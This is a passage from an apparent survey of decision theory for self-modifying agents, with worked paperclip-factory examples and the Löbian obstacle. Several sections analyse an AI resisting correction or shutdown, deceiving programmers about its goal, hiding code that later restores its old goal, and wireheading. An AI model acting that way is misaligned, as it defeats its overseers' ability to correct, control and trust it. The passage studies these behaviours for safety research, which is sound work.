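| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05 | declines |

The hedonistic agent assigns even today a utility of 1, because its formula evaluates each step with the utility function installed at that step. The ignorant agent expects the altered factory to produce 0.6 a day, because it assumes that its present policy will still run the factory. If "accept" comes first on its list, it will accept, and the factory will then produce paperclips worth 1.05 in total, not the 6 it expected. Everitt and colleagues measure every agent's performance this way, using the *original* utility function and correct predictions. By that measure, the hedonistic agent also gets 1.05.

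Better foresight would not help the hedonistic agent. Its second version correctly predicts that production will collapse to 0.05 a day but still computes a value of 10, because the new function gives an idle factory the maximum score. The ignorant agent evaluates outcomes by the right standard but predicts them incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the value function satisfies both of Gandhi's premises.

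The realistic agent refuses even rewrites that would only slightly reduce its expected output. A successor that produced *x* paperclips a day would be worth 0.6 + 9*x*, which reaches 6 only when *x* is 0.6. At 0.59 a day, the rewrite is worth 5.91, and the agent turns it down. A rewrite that improved the program's search so that it found a way to produce 0.9 a day would be worth 8.7, and the agent would install it at once. The agent objects to changing its own code only if the change would reduce the expected number of paperclips.

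A hedonistic agent may become harder to deal with after it has accepted. Suppose a technician will restore the paperclip function tomorrow and fix the bug permanently. The agent values that future at 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, compared with 10 if she leaves it alone, so it has a reason to stop her. Everitt and colleagues fear that in the worst case such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards. They also mention a more benign possibility, in which it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. In the factory, which of these happens could depend on a detail as small as whether the agent scores days after a shutdown as 0 or applies "return 1" to them too. They leave the exact conditions open, and their formal model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself.

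### From one offer to every offer

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. Theorem 14, on hedonistic agents, concerns any policy that installs "return 1" as the utility function at every step, whatever actions it takes in the world. After every history, such a policy has a hedonistic value at least as high as that of any other policy, because every future step scores 1 and the total reaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − γ). This is worrying because the agent's actions in the world no longer affect that value. Under the formula, an agent with this policy has no more reason to make paperclips than to flood the building.

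Theorem 15 compares two policies that are identical except that, after one particular history, they install different successors. Their ignorant values are equal because both policies take the same world actions, the probabilities and utilities do not depend on rewrites, and the values are calculated as if neither successor would ever act. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore rewrite itself at any step or never do so. The main danger is an accident, such as the agent damaging its own circuits because it gives no weight to what the damaged version would do.

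Theorem 16 supplies the guarantee for the realistic agent. Let the initial policy, π₁, be the best one by the realistic formula and the original utility function, u₁. Then at every later step *t*, whatever the agent has observed, the policy in force at that step satisfies

$$Q_1(h,\ \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h,\ \pi_1(h))$$

where *h* is the history that has actually come about and Q₁ is the realistic value by u₁. However many times the agent has rewritten itself, its next action is as good by the original function as the one that the original policy would have chosen. The theorem covers changes of utility function as well as changes of policy, because a realistic agent cares about a new utility function only for the behaviour it will lead to.

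Everitt and colleagues admit that a realistic agent's good performance is almost a tautology, since its formula is a correct prediction of its score by u₁. But the guarantee must still be proved to hold across successors. The original policy chooses only the first action, its successor chooses the next, and so on, so a small fault could in principle enter at any step.

Induction shows that every policy the agent appoints chooses optimally by the original utility function, u₁. The original policy acts on the first day and is optimal by assumption. Suppose that the policy in force on some day acts optimally by u₁ that day. Its action includes appointing the next day's policy. If it appointed a policy that would choose badly after some possible observation, it could instead have taken the same world action and appointed the original policy. The original policy would do at least as well after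 every observation and strictly better after that one. Because the world-model gives every observation some positive probability, appointing the original policy would give strictly higher expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that the action was optimal. The next day's policy must therefore choose optimally after every possible observation, and the same reasoning applies to the policy that it appoints.

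The risky machine with a free swap illustrates this step. A successor that never swaps does as well as the original policy if the machine is perfect, but gets 1 instead of 5.5 if it is faulty. With even odds, this lowers the average from 7.75 to 5.5, so the agent won't appoint that successor. If only one machine in a thousand were faulty, the difference would shrink to 0.001 × 4.5 = 0.0045, but the agent would still reject the successor. If the world-model gave a faulty machine zero probability, the two policies would tie and the agent might appoint either. The proof therefore requires every observation to have a positive probability.

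The proof also relies on two facts that need their own proofs. The first is that the value of acting optimally does not depend on the record of past rewrites, which matters because the proof compares futures with different records. The second is that a best policy exists, which is not obvious when the agent has infinitely many options. (If it could choose among successors worth 0.8, 0.89, 0.899 and so on, each would be worse than the next.) Everitt and colleagues prove both using an equivalence, also used by Demski and colleagues, between a self-modifying policy and a plain one with the same outward behaviour. An earlier result shows that a best plain policy exists. If that policy is given a name and selects itself again at every step, it is an optimal agent that never modifies itself.

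### What the agent does when options tie

Hibbard had already proved something close to this in 2012. He had proposed a kind of utility function that, in his examples, kept an agent from deluding itself about its environment, and he wanted to know whether the agent might rewrite that function and delude itself after all. In his model, too, a policy π takes a history and returns an action *a′* together with the policy π′ that will be in force afterwards. Its value is

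$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

where *ha′* is the history extended by the action. The agent picks the pair with the highest value. Hibbard adds a convention for ties. If one of the best pairs keeps the present policy, the agent chooses that pair. He also assumes a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program. His Proposition 4 then states that the agent always reappoints itself. If it ever did otherwise, some other policy would have to be strictly better, and therefore strictly better after at least one observation. But after that observation the agent would already be choosing the best pair there is.

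The convention seems reasonable, and Hibbard defends it by asking why an agent would bother to rewrite itself for no improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, has a similar rule. The program must first prove that the new version will do strictly better.

Everitt and colleagues object that Hibbard's result depends too heavily on the convention. His Proposition 4 shows that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself, but leaves open what optimal policies that break ties differently would do. Their Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, which makes it more useful to someone who has to rely on the machine. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself when two options tie, for instance by installing different code that produces the same behaviour, but its choices remain as good as before by the original utility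 function.

They also point out that Hibbard's statement would hold for ignorant agents. In the "return 1" case, the ignorant agent computes 6 for both options. With Hibbard's convention it would keep the paperclip function, but only because it saw nothing to gain from the change. It would still accept a harmful rewrite that came with a small benefit. Suppose the agent can divert power from its computer's cooling system to the production line. Today's output rises to 0.65, but overnight the heat corrupts the program, and the factory makes only 0.05 a day from then on. The ignorant agent computes 0.65 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.05, which is more than 6, so it turns off the cooling. The realistic agent computes 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.10 and leaves the cooling on.

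Hibbard explains that an agent can still correct its beliefs even though, under Proposition 4, it never changes its policy. It improves its world-model by looking back over what it has done and observed, and this kind of learning is part of the design from the start. The agent can't judge a more accurate model by looking forward, because it would have to make the forecast with the less accurate model it already has.

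### Where the guarantee stops

Theorem 16 applies only to histories that the agent's own choices lead to. Suppose the agent buys the dependable machine and appoints a successor that will run it perfectly but would have wrecked the risky one. The successor still counts as optimal, because the situation in which it would misbehave never comes up. That is harmless as long as the agent does exactly what it decides to do. If a fault garbled its order and the risky machine arrived, the theorem would no longer apply, because the agent had not chosen that situation.

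The theorem also concerns only the utility function, not the information that goes into it. An agent could keep the paperclip function intact and still tamper with its production figures. The theorem does not help either if the original function was a mistake, since a realistic agent will resist its programmers' attempts to correct it.

A larger assumption is that the agent knows what each rewrite will do. In the model, it selects a policy by name and knows how that policy behaves. A real agent would have to work out the consequences from code. Suppose the clip-making agent believes that the "return 1" command only changes the colour of the terminal's display. It then computes 6 whether or not it types the command, as the ignorant agent did, even though it uses the realistic formula. Everitt and colleagues consider removing this assumption an important next step, and suggest replacing it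 with a general ability to learn what self-modifications do.

The theorem further requires that the agent always find the very best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it falls short by some small amount ε. They measured how much of the attainable value such an agent might have lost by step *t*, counting from that step onwards, and found that in the worst case the loss is on the order of

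$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Since γ is less than 1, the first term grows exponentially until the loss reaches the most that any future can be worth.

The loss grows because of discounting. Suppose that the clip-making agent accepts any plan within 0.05 of the best total, and that it can appoint a successor that would run the factory normally for 46 days and leave it idle from the 47th day on. The successor would lose a future worth 6 on the 47th day, but discounted over 46 days, that loss reduces today's total by only 6 × 0.9⁴⁶, or about 0.047. This is within the margin, so the agent may appoint the successor. Measured on the 47th day, the loss is the full 6. An agent with the same margin that could not rewrite itself would avoid this loss, because it would choose afresh on the 47th day, when even a single idle day would reduce the total by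 0.6, far more than its margin.

Mistakes in the agent's knowledge are less dangerous. If the search is perfect but the utility function differs by up to ε a day from the one the designers intended, the worst-case loss is about 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that is 0.2, and it doesn't grow with time. Losses from slightly wrong probabilities or a slightly wrong discount factor don't grow with time either. Such an agent keeps doing what is best according to its almost correct knowledge, and it doesn't rewrite itself in ways that look worse by that knowledge. Tětek and colleagues show that in the worst case it loses no more than it would if it couldn't modify itself.

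They stress that these are worst cases and that an agent with an imperfect search need not deteriorate this badly or this fast. They also assume that nobody corrects it. Still, any agent that somebody could build will search imperfectly, and making the search more precise delays the worst case surprisingly little. If the clip-making agent's margin were ten times smaller, at 0.005, it might let a successor leave the factory idle for good from day 69 at the earliest, instead of day 47.

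## When the agent would change its utility function after all

An agent with perfect foresight, a perfect search and a fixed goal can still have good reason to replace that goal. The theorem that realistic agents make only harmless rewrites assumes that the agent's prospects depend on what it does, not on what its code looks like. That assumption fails if someone reads the code and treats the agent differently because of it, if the code takes up memory the agent could put to better use, or if the agent's goal is about the code itself.

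### Omohundro's three exceptions

Omohundro named a case of each kind, and all of them arise because a utility function has to be physically stored. In one, an agent's utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function equals zero. Suppose the factory agent scored a day as 1 if its stored function was "return 0", and as 0 otherwise. If it left its code alone, every day would score 0. If it installed "return 0" overnight, every day from tomorrow would score 1, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent would therefore make the change, even though this would erase its only goal. Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build such a system.

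An agent whose goals depend on an unknown fact does not need to change its utility function when it learns that fact. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, mention an agent that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. The agent can settle the conjecture without rewriting its utility function, because the function already covers both answers. Its only reason to delete the half that no longer applies would be to save memory.

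Saving memory is another of Omohundro's exceptions. Suppose the clip-making agent's utility function includes a huge table for scoring clips made of alloys that the factory has never had. Deleting the table would free enough memory to improve the search and raise output from 0.6 a day to 0.61. But if one of those alloys became the only metal available, the successor would assign those clips no value and make none. Deleting the table is worthwhile if the chance of this is below about 1.6 percent, since 0.984 × 0.61 is roughly 0.6. Omohundro thought this case unlikely to matter much either.

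He found the remaining exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, more interesting. An agent may gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and showing the new function to an opponent. Suppose a rival can raid the clip-making agent's warehouse, which would reduce the value of the agent's future from 6 to 4. Retaliating would reduce it by another 1 and recover nothing, so a paperclip maximiser wouldn't do it, and a rival who knows this can raid safely. If the rival can see that the agent values revenge, it may stay away, which leaves the agent with 6. If the rival raids anyway, the agent retaliates and ends up with 3. If a raid would otherwise be certain, the change is worth making by the original function when it has more than a one in three chance of preventing the raid.

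Philosophers had studied this structure in human choices. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) discussed situations in which a person's preferences, beliefs or intentions affect what other people choose to do. Having a preference then has consequences besides the actions it leads to.

### A mixed goal under threat of shutdown

Miller and colleagues, who build on the revenge case, begin with a story about a paperclip maximiser that improves itself to roughly human level. Its programmers worry it will one day turn them into paperclips, but hope it will make them rich and famous. Instead of switching it off, they ask what it can do to calm their fears. The agent considers promising to look after them. But once the threat of being switched off had passed, it would make more paperclips by breaking the promise, and the programmers can see this.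 It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires.

Suppose the clip-making agent faces the same threat. If it keeps its goal, it has a 5 percent chance of surviving with a future worth 6, so keeping the goal is worth 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. If it adopts the mixed goal, the programmers will certainly leave it running, and half of its production will go to paperclips. That gives 0.3 a day, or 3 in total. The paperclip function is the one doing the scoring, and it favours the mixed goal by ten to one. (Equal weights don't guarantee an equal split, because an agent that simply added the two scores might put all its capacity into whichever was easier to raise. Multiplying them would reward a balance.)

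The agent would keep its old goal only if its chance of surviving with that goal were above one half. If that chance were 5 percent, it would accept any successor that devoted more than 5 percent of the factory to paperclips. But it has no reason to offer the programmers more than they insist on, so the size of the concession depends on how well they bargain.

Omohundro had described similar bargains. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A system that had lost a war would rather keep part of its original goal than be destroyed, and a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to avoid confinement.

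Miller and colleagues argue that the best behaviour sometimes includes changing the utility function. They imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will shoot unless his victim's utility function changes. Acting differently won't satisfy him, because he is checking the function itself. The example answers the objection that an agent never gains by changing its function, since it could adopt any behaviour that is better by the old function and keep that function.

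They give three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases. The agent must expect the change to lead to better results by its old function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. An agent that quickly became the most powerful thing in its environment would probably not meet the second condition. A weaker agent could also fight, and the 5 percent could be its chance of winning. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI less likely to win a conflict with humanity also has less motive to start one, because it must weigh conflict against what it could expect from cooperating.

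### Why the agent doesn't just pretend

The agent would do better still if it could keep its goal and convince the programmers that it had changed. If it succeeded, it would get the full 6. If the programmers would shut it down when they caught it, pretending is worth 6 times the chance of success, which beats the mixed goal whenever that chance is above one half. The agent in the story decides that its programmers would probably catch it. If the chance of being caught were 80%, pretending would be worth only 1.2.

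The reply therefore depends on how well people can read the code. This is easier with a hand-coded agent because its utility function is written out. But the function refers to things in the world-model, so an inspector who reads "programmers' desires" in the code has to check that the label stands for what the programmers want. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent that wants to prove it has really changed its utility function might rewrite its code to make the goal easier to read. They also suggest that a group of agents could let a trusted program examine their code and reveal only their utility functions.

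Miller and colleagues accept that the agent's best option would have been to fool the programmers and turn on them later, if it had been able to. Their argument therefore applies best to an agent that is clever enough to see the advantage of changing its goal but not clever enough to deceive the people checking it. A more intelligent agent might have no reason to make an honest change.

A subtler trick is to adopt the mixed goal for real and hide a program that later restores the old one. The successor wouldn't want the old goal back, so the program would have to work without its consent. The benefit depends on the delay. If the paperclip goal came back after 30 days, the discounted total would rise only from 3 to about 3.13, and a 5 percent risk of discovery and immediate shutdown would outweigh the gain. If it came back after 5 days, the total would be about 4.77, and the agent could accept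 a risk of up to 37 percent. Miller and colleagues expect successors to use resources searching themselves for such programs, and expect other agents to worry about them. The searching and the worry both reduce the benefit of changing the goal.

### How far the goal can drift

An agent that agrees to one change may later agree to another that it would have rejected under its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To make it binding, each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. Under their mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants there to be no paperclips, although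 it approved each change under the goal it had at the time.

The agent could have protected its old goal by adding a clause to the mixed goal that heavily penalized any later change that was bad for paperclips. But if the clause made it easier for the agent to drop its new concern for thumbtacks, an ally might trust the agent less, which could make the deal less valuable.

Visible changes of goal can also backfire when several agents make them. If two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one that visibly prefers nothing to any share below $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will both get nothing. An agent can also lose by making itself unable to lie. Suppose it is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it can't lie, its silence reveals when the castle is weak, and the attacker destroys it. If everyone knows that the agent can lie,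 the attacker stays uncertain and only raids the surrounding fields, which may be better for the agent on average.

Miller and colleagues challenge the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. They accept that nearly every such pair can go together in some environment, but deny that this is true of every environment. Where others can read and punish an agent's goal, a more intelligent agent will see more reasons to change it. Their extreme case has many equally advanced agents competing for scarce resources, where being slightly less competitive than a neighbour is fatal. If the agents can't coordinate, the survivors might give nearly all the weight in their utility functions to influencing one another, and might even converge on the same function. Miller and colleagues call this convergence only a possibility,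 and it depends on several demanding assumptions, whereas the shutdown case requires only one person who can read the code and turn off the power.

### Discounting that reverses preferences

An agent can also have reason to rewrite itself when nobody else is involved. Suppose the clip-making agent's programmers had replaced its geometric discounting with a weight of 1/(1 + delay), so that today counts fully, tomorrow counts half as much and the day after a third as much. This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people. Many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks.

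Suppose the agent's utility is the number of clips, and it can deliver either 10 on day 1 or 16 on day 2. It doesn't have to choose until day 1.

| When the agent compares them | 10 clips on day 1 | 16 clips on day 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10 × 1/2 = 5 | 16 × 1/3 = 5.33 | 16 clips |
| Day 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 10 clips |

The agent learns nothing new overnight, but it abandons its plan. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem for a person deciding how to spread consumption over time. He showed that if the weight given to a date depends only on how far away it is, people are sure to keep to their plans only if they discount geometrically, which means at a constant rate. Someone who foresees the problem can restrict their own later choices, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to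 the mast, which Strotz calls precommitment. Or they can choose the best plan that their later self will follow, which he calls consistent planning.

An agent with access to its own code can precommit directly, by installing a successor on day 0 that keeps using the day 0 weights. On day 1 that successor will compare 10 × 1/2 with 16 × 1/3 and wait for the larger delivery. The agent would give up to one of the 16 clips to do this, since 15 clips on day 2 are worth 5 on day 0, the same as 10 clips on day 1.

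Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which discounting schemes avoid such reversals. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent gives at time *k* to a reward at time *t*, with $d^1_t$ for the weights it started with. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each *k*, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

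The agent may rescale all the remaining weights as time passes, but it must keep their ratios the same. The hyperbolic agent breaks this rule because the ratio of day 1's weight to day 2's is 3:2 on day 0 but 2:1 on day 1. An agent that never changes its original weights satisfies the rule, whatever those weights are.

But the successor with frozen weights behaves rather differently from the original, which always requires twice as many clips to wait from today until tomorrow. On day 100, the successor compares weights of 1/101 and 1/102, so it will wait a day for 1 percent more. The discounting that becomes permanent also depends on when the agent can first rewrite itself. An agent that first gets access to its code on day 1 would freeze a different set of weights and take the 10 clips.

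If the agent can't rewrite itself, accurate prediction still helps. Suppose that on day 0 someone offers it an immediate benefit worth 5.2 in place of both deliveries. A naive agent declines because it plans to wait for the 16 clips, worth 5.33. An agent that knows it will take the 10 clips tomorrow values waiting at only 5 and accepts the offer. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning by an agent that wrongly anticipates its own actions. That describes the naive agent, which, like an ignorant agent, wrongly expects to wait. But correct anticipation doesn't remove the conflict between the agent's preferences on the two days, since the agent still can't get the 16 clips it prefers on day 0.

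In the worst case, a naive agent gets nothing. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that looks only two steps ahead, counts both steps equally and ignores everything later. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, then for 3/4, and so on. It always plans to wait one more step, because the next reward is larger and within its horizon, so it never stops. An agent that discounts geometrically at 0.9 would wait twice and take the 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious problems of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead, probably because few games have such a reward structure. They also prove that small departures from consistent discounting, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

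Simulations have given similar results. *Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) reproduced several theoretical predictions with geometric, hyperbolic and other discounting in a simple simulated environment. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compared learning agents on 50 Atari games and found that a time-consistent version of hyperbolic discounting scored higher than an inconsistent one in 33 of them. The scores were averaged over only three training runs per game, and the agents had learned their policies, so the comparison is only loosely relevant to a hand-coded agent. It does suggest that how much inconsistency hurts performance varies a lot from one task to another.

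### Why causal decision theorists build something else

Causal decision theory gives an agent a different reason to rewrite itself. The usual example is Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A contains $1,000, and Box B contains $1 million if a predictor expected the person to leave Box A. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives an argument for each choice. One is that people who take only Box B tend to end up rich. The other is that the contents are already fixed, so leaving Box A just loses $1,000. Causal decision theorists accept the second argument and take both boxes.

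In the factory version, the boxes are an open crate of supplies worth 0.1 to the clip-making agent and a closed crate worth either 3 or nothing. The predictor will read the agent's program at midnight and fill the closed crate only if she expects the agent to leave the open one. She is right 99 percent of the time. The agent knows all this the evening before, while it can still rewrite itself.

If the agent keeps its current program, it will take both crates in the morning, because their contents are fixed by then. The closed crate will be full only if the predictor makes a mistake, so keeping the program is worth 0.01 × 3 + 0.1 = 0.13. A successor that takes only the closed crate is worth 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. Causal decision theory itself recommends the rewrite, because rewriting before midnight causes the predictor to fill the crate.

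If the predictor had read the program yesterday, rewriting it now couldn't affect what is in the closed crate. Whatever the chance that the closed crate was full, a successor that left the open crate would get 0.1 less, so the agent would reject it. The agent therefore wants a successor that leaves the open crate if the predictor read the program after the rewrite, and takes both crates if she read it before. Such a successor no longer follows causal decision theory, but it doesn't follow evidential decision theory either, because an evidential decision theorist would leave the open crate in both cases.

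The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that problems like Newcomb's are the norm, and that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use causal decision theory would therefore soon rewrite itself to stop using it. But an agent has nothing to gain from the rewrite if it expects no one to predict its choices from its code, so how soon an agent would stop using the theory depends on whom it expects to deal with.

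The agent could get the same result by changing its goal. If it added a penalty of 0.2 for taking the open crate, it would leave the crate in the morning even with its causal decision rule. Conversely, an agent that could visibly commit itself to retaliating would deter the rival without valuing revenge. Some apparent reasons to change a goal are therefore reasons to change how the agent makes decisions. The villain with the brain scanner is different because he demands a change in the goal itself, so no decision rule will satisfy him.

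### Which changes affect the final goal

One way to tell whether a rewrite has changed the final goal is to check whether the agent and its successor would rank outcomes in the same order. The successor that leaves the open crate passes this test. It still ranks futures by paperclips and differs only in how it picks actions, so only the means have changed. Deleting the table of alloys to save memory also changes only the means, as long as those metals never arrive. If they do arrive, the successor will score some paperclips at zero, so the deletion will have changed the goal.

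The taste for revenge, the mixed goal and "return 0" all change the final goal. An agent with the mixed goal would sacrifice some paperclips for its programmers even after they had lost the power to switch it off. The original agent makes the change because it serves the old goal, but the successor acts only on the new one. The clip-making agent's paperclip goal is therefore stable when nobody can read its code and unstable when a sufficiently threatening inspector can.

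The test can't be applied to the hyperbolic agent before its rewrite, because the agent has no single ranking of futures to compare. It prefers 16 clips on day 2 to 10 on day 1, but reverses that preference a day later. It gets a fixed utility function over whole futures only when it freezes its weights. The hedonistic agent that accepted "return 1" had no fixed function either, because it judged each step by whichever function was installed at the time. Miller and colleagues interpret a related case differently, in which an agent tampers with the memory unit that measures its progress. They think the designers were wrong about the agent's goal from the start, and that it had always been trying to maximise the number in the memory unit and made progress only to raise that number.

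## Whether the agent can trust the code it writes

So far the agent has known what each successor would do before installing it, so it could choose between them by arithmetic. But an agent usually rewrites itself to become better at finding plans, and it can't work out in advance every plan a better planner will find. It may therefore misjudge a rewrite and lose its goal, even though it wants to keep it.

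Arbital describes an agent in this position as one that knows of no improvement that would preserve its goal, though it would choose such an improvement if it had one. The agent could keep its goal by being cautious and leaving its code alone. However, an expected-utility maximiser is only as cautious as its sums tell it to be. Suppose the clip-making agent finds a rewrite that would raise output from 0.6 a day to 0.9, but that might garble the utility function, after which the factory would make only 0.05 a day. If the chance of garbling is *q*, installing the rewrite tonight is worth

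$$0.6 + 0.9\,[(1-q) \times 9 + q \times 0.5] = 8.7 - 7.65\,q$$

and leaving the code alone is worth 6. The agent therefore accepts any risk up to about 35 percent.

Smaller risks can accumulate. A rewrite with a 1 percent risk of garbling is worth making if it raises output by a little over 1 percent. About fifty such rewrites would take the factory from 0.6 to nearly full capacity, but the chance that the agent still had its goal would then be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. The agent would prefer safe versions of these rewrites and accepts the risky ones only because it has no others. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule out this outcome, because it assumes that the agent knows how every policy on its menu behaves.

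### Predicting a successor in the abstract

The agent needs some basis for the 1 percent figure. If the successor is the better planner, the agent can't get the figure by listing the successor's plans and checking each one, since an agent that could list them would already plan just as well. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on LessWrong, is about how to reason about a system, often one very like oneself, without being able to predict its exact outputs. Its example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and would be good at it.

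In a paper whose abstract appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that the standard framework of expected-utility maximisation leaves out this kind of reasoning. The six-line program, for example, needs a list of outcomes with their probabilities to score "install the successor", and those outcomes depend on everything the successor will do. The program assumes that the world-model can supply the list.

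Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs. A proof can show something about all of a successor's choices without examining them individually, just as a proof about even numbers doesn't check them one at a time. They doubted that real agents would act on proofs alone, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

### The Gödel machine

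Schmidhuber had already designed a proof-based agent in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, perhaps a poor one, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, all the initial software (including the searcher itself), whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function of their choice, such as total expected reward. It systematically tries programs that print proofs. When one of them prints a proof that a particular rewrite would raise expected utility, the machine installs that rewrite.

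Schmidhuber's later overview, *2006* (2007), even allows for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. A machine that installed such a rewrite too early could no longer search for a better one, so the proof has to compare installing the rewrite now with continuing to search. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, because the machine has first proved that it would gain nothing by looking for alternatives.

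Suppose the clip-making agent works this way and has found a perfectly safe rewrite that gives 0.9 a day but deletes the searcher. Installing it tonight is worth 8.7. Another day of searching might turn up a rewrite that gives 0.95 a day. If it does, waiting is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.81 × 9.5 = 8.835. If it doesn't, the agent installs the first rewrite a day late, and waiting is worth 8.43. Waiting is better only if the chance of success is above two thirds, so the agent needs a proof that the chance is lower than that before it installs the first rewrite.

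"Optimal" here means optimal according to the axioms, among rewrites whose benefit can be proved from them. Some useful rewrites may have no such proof, and the machine will never make them. The proof also concerns expected utility, not whether the goal survives. If the axioms put the risk of garbling at 10 percent, the machine could prove that the risky rewrite is worth 7.935, which is more than 6, and would then install it.

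Some useful rewrites, such as a faster way of multiplying two numbers, are fairly easy to prove. The difficult ones are those that produce a successor that will itself act on proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined that case in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. To keep the logic simple, suppose the clip-making agent's goal is all or nothing, and output must never fall below 0.6 a day. Call an action safe if it won't cause such a fall. The agent acts only when its proof system, *T*, proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor with the same proof system and the same rule but a faster search. To approve this successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The natural argument has three steps:

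1. The successor takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, if the successor takes an action, the action is safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. It also has to prove step 2 within *T*, and in general it can't, even though step 2 seems harmless because the agent already relies on *T* for everything it does.

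The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Write ⊢ for "proves" and □φ for the statement "*T* proves φ". Then

$$\text{if}\quad T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \quad\text{then}\quad T \vdash \varphi$$

In other words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when *T* proves φ anyway.

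The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves that □φ implies φ. Adding "φ is false" to *T* as an axiom gives a new system, which proves that □φ is also false, meaning that *T* does not prove φ. But if *T* doesn't prove φ, the new system is consistent, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof of φ in *T*. The new system therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so *T* proves φ.

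For the clip-making agent, φ is a statement such as "swapping the machine is safe". The agent can take step 2 for the swap if it has already proved that the swap is safe. To approve the successor outright, it would have to prove the same for every action the successor might ever take, which is the work it wanted the successor to do.

The programmers can't solve this problem by adding step 2 to the axioms. If they gave the agent an extended system whose axioms included trust in that same system, one of the axioms would be "if this system proves that flooding the building is safe, then flooding the building is safe". By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove that flooding is safe. It would also prove every other statement, so the agent would approve anything.

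### Why each successor would need a weaker system

An agent can trust a system weaker than its own. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic together with a description of the factory. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ extend *T*₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₂ can complete step 2 for a successor that uses *T*₁, and that successor can do the same for one that uses *T*₀. The agent that uses *T*₀ can't approve a successor that also uses *T*₀. An agent that started with *T*₁₀₀₀ and rewrote itself daily would run out of levels in less than three years. Each successor would also be able to prove less than its predecessor, so it might have to refuse safe actions that the original agent could have taken.

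Handing over to a different system of equal strength doesn't help either. Suppose *T* and *S* trusted each other. Then *S* could prove that *T* is consistent. *T* could check that proof and, because it trusts *S*, accept the conclusion. *T* would then have proved its own consistency, which a consistent system can't do.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They found technical constructions that let a logical agent keep approving successors, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. In particular, they still had no satisfactory decision rule for self-modifying agents that, like the clip-making agent, reason with probabilities.

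### Replacing proof with probability

Probabilities offer a way round the obstacle. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. He didn't show that probabilistic agents tile, so Demski and colleagues tried to prove it for agents that maximise expected utility.

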